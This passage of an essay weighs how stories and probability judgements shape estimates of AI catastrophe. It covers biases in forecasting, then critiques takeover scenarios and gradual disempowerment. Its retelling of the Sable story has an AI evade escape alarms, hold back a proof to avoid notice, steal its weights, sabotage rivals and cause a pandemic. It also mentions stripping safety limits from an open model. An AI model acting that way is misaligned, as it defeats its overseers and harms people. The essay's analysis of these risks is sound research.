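One reasonable objection to the Polish result is that different people answered the two questions, so no forecaster contradicted herself. Those who read about Poland learned of a route to the event that the others may have missed, which can be a sensible reason to raise an estimate. On this view, the others' estimates were too low because they lacked imagination, and the story improved the judgement of those who read it. The objection doesn't apply to the students who ranked both statements about Linda, or to the doctors who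 ranked both sets of symptoms, but it matters for AI scenarios. A reader whose estimate rises after a story may have learned something or may have been swayed by its detail, and she can't tell which from the size of the rise.

Another objection is that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made this argument, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men were in each group, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the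 men were over 55.

So people can follow the rule when the question shows them that one group is part of another. An AI catastrophe scenario doesn't show this, because it describes one future rather than a hundred. The researchers also designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results don't show how common these errors are in ordinary life.

### Imagining an event, and splitting it up

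A story can affect a person's judgement even when she isn't comparing two statements. Researchers had already found that explaining how an event could happen makes it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that imagining the event was enough. He tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning became more likely to predict that he would win, and the same was true for Gerald Ford.

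Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested this with events in people's own lives instead of politics. Participants who were asked to imagine winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who were asked to imagine themselves watching and enjoying cable television later subscribed more often than others when given the chance.

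Kahneman and Tversky explained such effects in a 1982 essay, "The Simulation Heuristic". They proposed that people use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, in which they judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine events leading to it. A student who has just pictured Carter's victory can easily picture it again when asked who will win. In the Istanbul experiment, a forecaster asked only about a diplomatic break has to invent a reason for it, while one who reads about Poland is given a reason. In the case of Mr P, the motive also supplies a reason.

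Judging how likely an event is by how easily we can imagine it often works, since everyday events are both common and easy to imagine. It fails when something other than the event's frequency makes it easy to imagine. In a narrative scenario, for example, a skilled writer has already imagined the events and filled in the awkward gaps. Later experiments found that imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, which may matter for a subject that people read about every week. But nearly all this research used elections, arrests or consumer goods, which participants already knew a lot about. Separate experiments are needed to find out how far the findings apply to AI catastrophe.

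Splitting an outcome into cases can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked some people for the probability that an American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. They asked others about the same set of deaths, split into heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes". Those answers averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler explained this with *support theory*. Each description of an event has support, *s*, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. "Natural causes" usually brings less to mind than "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", so unpacking a broad category into named cases tends to raise its judged probability.

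Unpacking can make people more accurate. Roughly nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the people who answered case by case were closer to the truth, though their estimates were still much too low. A list of ways AI could kill a billion people will probably also raise readers' estimates. Whether it corrects an oversight or inflates an estimate that was already too high depends on where readers started, and there are no mortality data for AI catastrophe to check their estimates against.

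### What happened when experts imagined many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political predictions from experts. He sorted the experts into two types, *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms. Hedgehogs explain the world through one big idea, while foxes draw on many sources and tools. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes foxes as comfortable with uncertainty and often happy to say "maybe".

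Foxes predicted better than hedgehogs and were also better at changing their minds. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have revised their beliefs after a surprising result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes in *Expert Political Judgment* made about 59% of that revision and hedgehogs only 19%.

Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), points out that Tetlock's test of scenario planning produced a "fascinating exception" to the foxes' good record. In scenario planning, consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would, then to write full stories about the forces that could lead to each one. The technique looks like a way to turn hedgehogs into foxes.

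Tetlock described the test in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists and non-specialists about the futures of Canada and Japan. In the Canadian exercise, participants judged the chances of two broad outcomes, that the federation would hold together or that Quebec would leave. They also worked through more detailed scenarios of how each outcome might come about, and judged the chances of those.

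Suppose an expert gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. She then considers four ways it could break up, and gives 15% to a negotiated exit after a referendum, 12% to a split after an economic crisis, 10% to a unilateral declaration, and 8% to all other routes. Each figure seems reasonable, but they add up to 45%, well above her original 25%. If her estimates for the various ways of staying together still add up to 75%, her probabilities total 120%.

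Tetlock's participants gave alternative scenarios probabilities that summed to more than one, and the foxes made this error worst. CXO Advisory, summarising Tetlock's book, lists it as the danger of open-mindedness. Foxes take each new scenario seriously and raise its probability a little, but they don't lower the probabilities of the others enough. Hedgehogs are less prone to the error because they reject any scenario that conflicts with their theory, though the same stubbornness makes them poor forecasters elsewhere.

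Something similar happens when experts think about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. But the more effort experts spent exploring alternative histories, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

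An expert can easily make the total come to 100% by dividing every figure by the sum, but this leaves much of the inflation in place. In the invented example, break-up then gets 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%. That is still 50% higher than the expert's original 25%, although she has learned nothing new about Canada and has only imagined what might happen. The outcome doesn't settle which figure was better. Canada held together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters came within about a percentage point of choosing independence.

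### Using several stories to correct for one

Advocates of scenario planning knew about the conjunction fallacy and thought they could use it. Long-range planners are often overconfident. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains next year's profit margin, for example, they give one that is too narrow. A vivid story about an extreme future makes that future seem more likely, which should widen the range. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) concluded from four experiments that the psychological benefit of scenarios seems to come from using one set of biases to counteract another. Two of the experiments examined people's confidence ranges, and two examined whether their beliefs were coherent.

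Later evidence is mixed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only two earlier experiments on scenarios and confidence. Schoemaker's business students gave wider confidence ranges after using scenarios, but he had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts five decades ahead, including the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who read scenarios were more confident than a control group who didn't.

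Phadnis and colleagues ran their own tests with people who did this kind of planning professionally, such as transport executives and government planners. At an American state transport department, experts judged 16 possible investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, recommending for or against each one and stating their confidence. They then spent a morning on one scenario, watching a video, holding a discussion, and dividing poker chips among the investments they thought useful in that future. In the afternoon they saw how the investments fared in the other scenarios. A second workshop, at an ocean port, used 15 investments and a finer scale.

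Experts changed 55% of their individual judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second, but their average confidence hardly changed. At the port, it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. Experts became more favourable to investments that did well in the scenario they had worked on, and less favourable to those that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments.

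These workshops had no control group either, and neither Schoemaker's students nor Phadnis's executives were judging a catastrophe. Still, the result is a warning to any organisation that plans with a single AI scenario. If experts' advice follows the scenario they happen to receive, whoever picks the scenario strongly influences the advice. Using several contrasting scenarios at least makes the advice depend less on any one of them, and the preference for flexible investments is sensible when the future is uncertain.

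Tetlock later used scenarios differently. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock's team trained some participants in developing scenarios and others in probability, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities and consider best and worst cases, but also to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that about an hour of training had improved forecasts by about 10%. That figure is for the training in general, so it doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed, but the combination does at least address the fault he found in 2005. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the weaknesses of scenarios and forecasts as mirror images. Unlike a bare probability, a scenario can give people what Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience"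 of situations with no precedent.

### The opposite mistake

The conjunction rule makes the exact story of *AI 2027* improbable because it has many steps, but it doesn't follow that the deaths at the end of its race branch are improbable. Other routes may lead to the same outcome. Even if nobody stole Agent-2's weights, the race between the two countries might be close for some other reason, or the American company might be careless without any race. To estimate the chance of the outcome, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the routes, including those nobody has written.

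Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give too low a figure for the route itself. The standard example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver on Donald Trump's bid for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which he reported as about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance overall, but prediction markets gave him 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015. The more likely error was assuming that, after winning four stages, he would still have only a 50% chance at each of the next two. Getting that far meant Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had first assumed.

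Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He identified three causes:

- People multiply the chances of each stage as they look today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Even those who know this find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough for a purely imagined success.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it.
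- They prefer middling probabilities and shy away from figures like 97%, so enough stages will drive any product towards zero.

Underestimating each step can greatly lower the estimate for the whole chain. If each of ten steps has a 97% chance given the ones before, the chain has a 74% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85%, so as not to sound overconfident, gets 20%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps, and he recommends abandoning the method of multiplying step probabilities.

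That goes too far, because the multiplication itself is correct. Yudkowsky had criticized a post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his figures already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he could see only one main route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a surprising success, and took that as a reason to hold such estimates less firmly. He also said the method works well for businesses that estimate what share of people will get through each step on the way to a sale. Multiplying those shares gives a better estimate than guessing the total directly.

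Kaufman's example is a good defence of the arithmetic, but a business can count how many customers pass each step, and there is no similar count of AI systems that have hidden their goals and then escaped control. Experts may also have trouble judging late steps that assume an extreme event has already happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' advantage in forecasting grew under some imagined conditions, such as Iran acquiring a nuclear bomb, but disappeared when they imagined a nuclear war. The later steps of an AI catastrophe scenario look more like the nuclear war condition than the Iran one.

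*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many alternative routes produces a very large total. Suppose there are 20 separate routes to a disaster, no two of which can happen together, and each has a true chance of 0.5%. The total is 10%. A forecaster who estimates each at a modest-sounding 2% gets 40%. People rarely do this sum explicitly. More often, someone says that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the listener is left to feel that the total must be high.

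### Which mistake to expect

The likely error in a person's estimate depends a good deal on how she reached it. If she has read one well-told story and judged its probability as a whole, her estimate for that story is probably too high, particularly if the plot includes causes she hadn't thought of. If she has assigned probabilities between 50% and 80% to each of a long list of required stages, their product is probably too low, and more so if she wrote the list to refute the claim. A long list of alternative routes to the outcome pushes the estimate up instead, as it did for Tetlock's foxes. The same person can make two of these mistakes, first overrating a story she has read and then dismissing the outcome because a critic has shown the story to be improbable.

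The habit of not multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps may have a sensible origin. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point could help explain it. In many real chains, success at one stage is evidence of strength at the next, so later stages are more likely to succeed than they look from the start. People who are used to such chains will overrate a chain whose steps are independent, like ten separate locks. Most AI stories have steps of both kinds. An AI system that has fooled one set of inspectors will probably fool the next, but its success tells us very little about whether two governments will sign a treaty.

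Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging likelihood by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. People who disagree about AI tend to disagree about which outcome requires the long series of steps. Those who expect catastrophe think safety does, since developers must notice the problem, solve it in time and get their rivals to do the same. Sceptics think a takeover does, because the AI has to acquire a hidden goal, escape detection, gather resources and defeat every defence. If each side splits the other's outcome into ten steps and gives each step an 80% chance, catastrophe and safety each get 11%, which leaves 78% for futures that neither side has described.

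## What does a story about a single AI system assume?

In a *single-system story*, one AI system, or many copies of it acting together, gains decisive power over everyone else. The companies, dates and weapons vary, but nearly all such stories need five things to be true:

1. One system gains a large lead in capability.
2. Its goals conflict with human interests.
3. It conceals this from the people who could stop it.
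4. It obtains the means to act, such as money, computers and human helpers.
5. Defenders do not keep pace.

The race ending of *AI 2027* has this structure, although it leaves two misaligned systems sharing power. A purer example is the story of Sable, which takes up three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

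### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story set in the near future about an AI system named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and leaves it working overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Within an hour, its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms can no longer detect a plan to escape. Its training rewarded it for seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently, and it concludes that it could achieve more without Galvanic's limits. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

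Galvanic is pleased with the results, trains Sable further on them and sells it to other companies. Copies of Sable steal its weights and start an unmonitored copy elsewhere. Over the following months they earn money as remote freelancers, befriend isolated people, influence lobbyists and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable then causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and robots replace the dead workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it learns to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people, and they die out, possibly just as a side effect of its industry.

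During the pandemic, which Sable caused, doctors rely on cures designed by a smaller public model called Sable-mini. Galvanic believes it made Sable-mini itself, but Sable has secretly replaced the model with a version of its own.

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that having only one is partly realistic. AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a professional player at the board game Go without a handicap, and ChatGPT were both basically alone in their class when they came out. They add that a small difference can matter enormously. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about an eighth of its size in 100 generations, but at 1.02 it grows about sevenfold. They expect AI to cross some similar threshold. They also say that one AI is easier to write about than several factions,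 and they think the number makes little difference to the ending.

ChatGPT is a weak precedent for the lead Sable needs, because ChatGPT's rivals caught up. Sable has to stay ahead for years, and the story makes this possible by having it sabotage its competitors.

### What a single story can show

A story this narrow lets a reader follow one mechanism without also tracking a war or an economic crisis. In this story, a company rewards its AI for good results without being able to see how it reached them, and unknowingly strengthens a goal the company never intended.

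A reader can also change one part of the story and see whether the plot still works. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours did this when it adapted the story for a 40-minute video. AI in Context lists the differences between the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly. The makers concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for such a scenario. They tested how much the plot depends on Sable's unusual design, but kept all five premises.

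The story also shows where people could have chosen differently. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, points out that Galvanic's researchers might have stopped when Sable began thinking in a way their tools couldn't interpret. Better security might have kept its weights in the building, and stricter laboratory controls might have prevented the pandemic.

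Kraus finds some of the other choices implausible. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He also complains that Galvanic does no real safety testing. That seems too harsh, since in a passage AI in Context quotes, Galvanic has trained its models not to escape and checked its methods on earlier ones. Those methods fail because Sable thinks differently from the models Galvanic tested. Kraus and the book's authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, disagree about whether safety methods will fail in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one able to kill everyone, and Kraus doubts that the break will be so sharp.

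*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable could have become superintelligent almost at once, but that the story takes a slower path partly because a fast one would have felt less plausible. A critic who finds a weak step in the slow version therefore hasn't shown that the fast one would fail.

### Losing to a chess engine

In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story isn't a prediction. A few added choices make any particular path very unlikely, as the conjunction rule implies. They do predict the ending, because they think many paths lead to it. They compare this to playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. You can't predict its moves, but you can predict that you will lose, which their book calls "an easy call," as quoted by SuperSummary.

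In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, but that they didn't have the space. A hundred stories would help only if they varied the premises. If every story included an AI with an enormous lead and defenders who fell behind, their combined probability could be no higher than that of those shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case must rest on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed stories, and say that the optimistic ones they have seen tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

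A human loss to Stockfish is easy to predict because chess players and programs have ratings based on many past results. The lower-rated side's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point. The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record at 2882. With that gap of 818, the highest-rated human player in history would expect to score about one point in every 110 games. Nobody can calculate an expected score for humanity against a superintelligence, because there are no past games and no agreed rules.

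The sides would also start out unequal. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that chess players begin with identical forces and can both see the whole board, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and it couldn't see everything they were doing.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, measured how much extra material an ordinary player needs. He put his own rating at about 1100, which gave him one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish on equal terms. When he removed Stockfish's queen, he won about 90% of his games. Without its two bishops, he won about half. Without one rook, he needed around 50 games to get his first win. He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any advantage in intelligence.

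But the size of that advantage depends heavily on the opponent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that programs built for handicap games do much better when a queen down, because they choose moves on the assumption that their opponents will make human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test of one such program, which played 31 slow games without one of its rooks against people with an average rating of 2166, close to master level. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing quickly and handling up to 12 games at once. In fast games, a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even against a related program that starts without its queen. Someone of titotal's strength would probably lose most of those games.

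More time to think also helped the humans. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the program performed about 600 rating points better in games of a few minutes than in games with 90 minutes per player.

Superior play in chess can overcome a large handicap, but not every handicap, and players learn the limits by playing many games at each one. No one can replay a conflict with an AI under different handicaps. titotal himself says we can learn very little from his experiment about what would be equivalent to a queen in such a conflict. Secrets, inventions and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, but an AI caught early might still depend on its human opponents for electricity.

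*Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that an AI could win a struggle for control while still being worse than people at some tasks. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, beats every human player even though it misjudges some blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn.

A person playing against the chess engine Stockfish has a roughly even chance if she runs another copy and plays the moves it recommends. *Understanding AI* therefore asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

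### Would the defenders have AI too?

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's capabilities barely change. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

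Buterin's main example is the biological attack that ends the race branch. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected threefold, and better immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, and an outbreak would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. The individual factors are also rough guesses that assume nearly everyone adopts the measures.

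He expects defenders to win at computer security in the long run, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. His evidence for the trend is weak, since it is a chart of falling bug rates based on an AI-generated survey. His better argument is that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for critical systems, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

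He proposes that people protect themselves from manipulation with AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early version. He concedes that not everyone would have such a system in time, but thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

Buterin argues that these defences might deter a powerful AI with a lot to lose from attacking, if they made an attack likely to fail even partly. He doesn't claim that they would guarantee a human victory.

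Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a well-prepared rival with a trustworthy AI could defeat any particular plan, that slower progress would give defenders more time, and that the real event would probably be messier than the one in the story. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because in the scenario's race ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, though the published scenario doesn't describe this. He thought even a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome.

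Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, including how the protective tools get built and by whom. He predicted that the plot would run into trouble there, because by the time anyone could build the tools, the leading AI might already be undermining the builders.

In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem that Sable-mini illustrates. In *AI 2027*, the defensive technologies would come from AI systems, the best of which are working together against people. These systems could fail to invent a crucial defence, or supply a poor version of it. More companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the related argument that an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence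 would almost surely be dangerous itself.

Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that deliberately poor work could expose the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and investigate if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what an omission meant, because people already disagree about what AI companies should do, and neglecting a useful reform doesn't prove that a company has bad intentions. When Lukas Finnveden argued that united pressure from the staff would make a difference, Kokotajlo agreed but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

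The dispute depends on whether people outside the leading AI's control will have AI systems that are nearly as capable and that they can trust. If they do, Buterin's filters, code checkers and personal assistants become plausible, but otherwise these tools may be useless or serve the attacker.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was automating its own research. His team later guessed that the leading company's advantage in 2025 was two months at most. That small gap in capability is encouraging, but it predates any such automation and isn't evidence about trust. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned system, and Kokotajlo expected the extra work of aligning one to take more than three months. Lifland added that whether someone can build an aligned AI may matter less than whether people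 can find a reliable way to tell that it is aligned.

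## What changes when many technologies and systems interact?

In an *interacting-technologies account*, catastrophe comes from the combined effects of several technologies, AI systems and institutions, and none of the AI systems has to be misaligned. The danger therefore remains even if people can trust their AI systems and every company's AI does exactly what the company wants, conditions that would rule out most single-system stories.

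### From local disruptions to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

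She names three differences between the decisive and accumulative cases. The first is the source of the trouble, which is one superintelligence in the decisive case and many lesser AI systems, each causing local problems, in the accumulative case. The second is how the trouble spreads. A superintelligence could reach almost every important system, while ordinary disruptions travel along particular links, for example from trading software to banks. The third is how the damage develops. In the decisive case it accelerates in one direction from the start, while in the accumulative case society partly recovers from each setback but becomes a little worse at correcting itself.

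Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, hackers break in through household devices, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Some of these trends reinforce themselves. For example, when governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

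Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable. Riots follow, and people who no longer believe what they see or hear hinder efforts to restore order. Normally minor faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

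An attack on three continents' power grids would be terrible in any year, but under the accumulative hypothesis a healthier society would recover from it and the society of 2040 would not. Kasirzadeh asserts this more than she shows it. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but not that they cause irreversible collapse, since trade and daily life largely recovered within a few years.

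Her argument is stronger as a criticism of how people divide up the subject. Researchers commonly treat job losses, surveillance and disinformation as ethical or social problems, and extinction as a separate topic. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, told CNN in 2023 that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If social harms make a society less able to survive a shock, an estimate of extinction risk that ignores them will be too low.

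### Dangerous inventions without a rogue AI

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts that an AI might go rogue but thinks people give the possibility too much attention. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether people or machines use it.

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that speeds up science would therefore also speed up the discovery of weapons. Some of them might be cheap, easy to make and very hard to defend against. In the extreme case, a simple technology could end humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", and nobody knows of one. The philosopher Nick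 Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the *vulnerable world hypothesis*.

A well-behaved AI would refuse to help with such a weapon, but Nielsen expects this protection to be brief, because armies, open-source groups and rival companies will build versions with fewer limits, and people can remove the limits from models they download. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt did this to an open language model for a few hundred dollars, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

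Nielsen's later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), considers discoveries that become much more dangerous in combination. For example, splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron is harmless in itself, and a committee judging that discovery alone would have had little reason to worry. But once physicists found in 1939 that each split releases more neutrons, they could foresee a chain reaction, and with it a bomb.

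Even experts can overlook what is physically possible. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen fears that AI will uncover many such surprises much faster than people have, while defences will still develop only as fast as institutions can act.

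Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Countries control fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by limiting matches. These measures cost the United States more than $300 billion in one year. Markets provide safety when customers quickly notice its absence, as they do with air travel. They have done worse with asbestos, whose harm took decades to appear, and with air pollution, which harms third parties. He expects the market to supply aligned AI products, because customers want them, but to neglect defences against what those products help people discover.

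From this he concludes that much alignment work may be making things worse, because it makes AI a better product, which attracts money and speeds up development. His main example is the training method that made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience and so helped to start the current race. He calls the claim very strong and says he hopes he is wrong. One example doesn't settle the question, since companies might have raced ahead with less polite chatbots, and the net effect depends on how much danger the same work removes. He has no full alternative, but he favours work that builds defences and better government outside the AI companies, including the kind of defensive technology Buterin wants.

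The most serious objection to Nielsen is that people have coped with growing destructive power before. He raises it himself, noting that someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have predicted ruin and would not have foreseen the rule of law or democracy. He also agrees that responding to problems as they arise will work well in the short term, but replies that AI may shorten the time available to respond. Whether that is fatal depends on how vulnerable the world is, and he admits that people with different scientific backgrounds have very different intuitions about this.

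Nielsen's catastrophe could also be quick, since a cheap weapon might kill most people within months in a society that was otherwise functioning well. Interaction between technologies therefore differs from gradual decline, although writers often discuss the two together.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The danger Nielsen describes still requires a person or machine to use a weapon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how catastrophe could happen without anyone having to attack anyone else.

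*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes Kulveit's argument that economies, states and cultures serve people because they need human labour, thought and consent to function. This gives ordinary people leverage, because they can strike, shop elsewhere or vote a government out. A strike works because it stops the factory. If AI systems can run the factory, workers may still have the legal right to strike, but striking would lose most of its effect.

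*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the economic part as a chain of events. Capable AI spreads because it is useful, it takes people's jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. Chin points out that this chain is hard to break at the beginning because nearly everyone wants capable AI. Most safeguards have to come later, in how society adopts the technology and provides for people who lose their income.

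Changes in one institution can also weaken another. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to people without jobs. Those people then find it harder to win the benefits or laws that would protect them, and their influence falls further.

Two earlier works anticipated much of this. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that uses AI to pursue whatever it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while people slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they actually care about. Andrew Critch's multipolar stories (2021), in which many AI systems and companies share power, include one about automated firms that trade mainly with each other. These firms grow more productive every year and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. No single firm causes the disaster,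 and replacing any one would not prevent it.

One reply is that people would notice and vote for a share of the wealth while their votes still counted. Countries that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their citizens, offer mixed evidence. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

A second difficulty is that AI companies have human owners. If workers lose their leverage, power passes first to those owners, which is bad for most people but leaves some people in control. For humanity as a whole to lose power, the owners must lose it too. Competition might cause this. If companies that let AI make every decision outcompete those whose directors keep overruling it, the second group will go out of business. The argument therefore depends largely on how strong that competition would be and whether governments could restrain it.

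### Two survivable shocks

According to all three versions, assessing dangers separately will miss something. For example, suppose a country faces a 10% chance of a long blackout and a 10% chance of a banking panic next year, and it can survive either one but not both.

If a blackout and a financial panic each have a 10% chance of happening and are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if a blackout shuts down card payments and cash machines, raising the chance of a panic to 50%, the chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. The combination is still less likely than either shock alone, as the conjunction rule requires, but it is five times as likely as it would be if the shocks were independent.

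| Effect of a blackout on banks | Chance of a panic after a blackout | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| Banks prepare better | 2% | 0.2% |
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Payments fail | 50% | 5% |
| A panic always follows | 100% | 10% |

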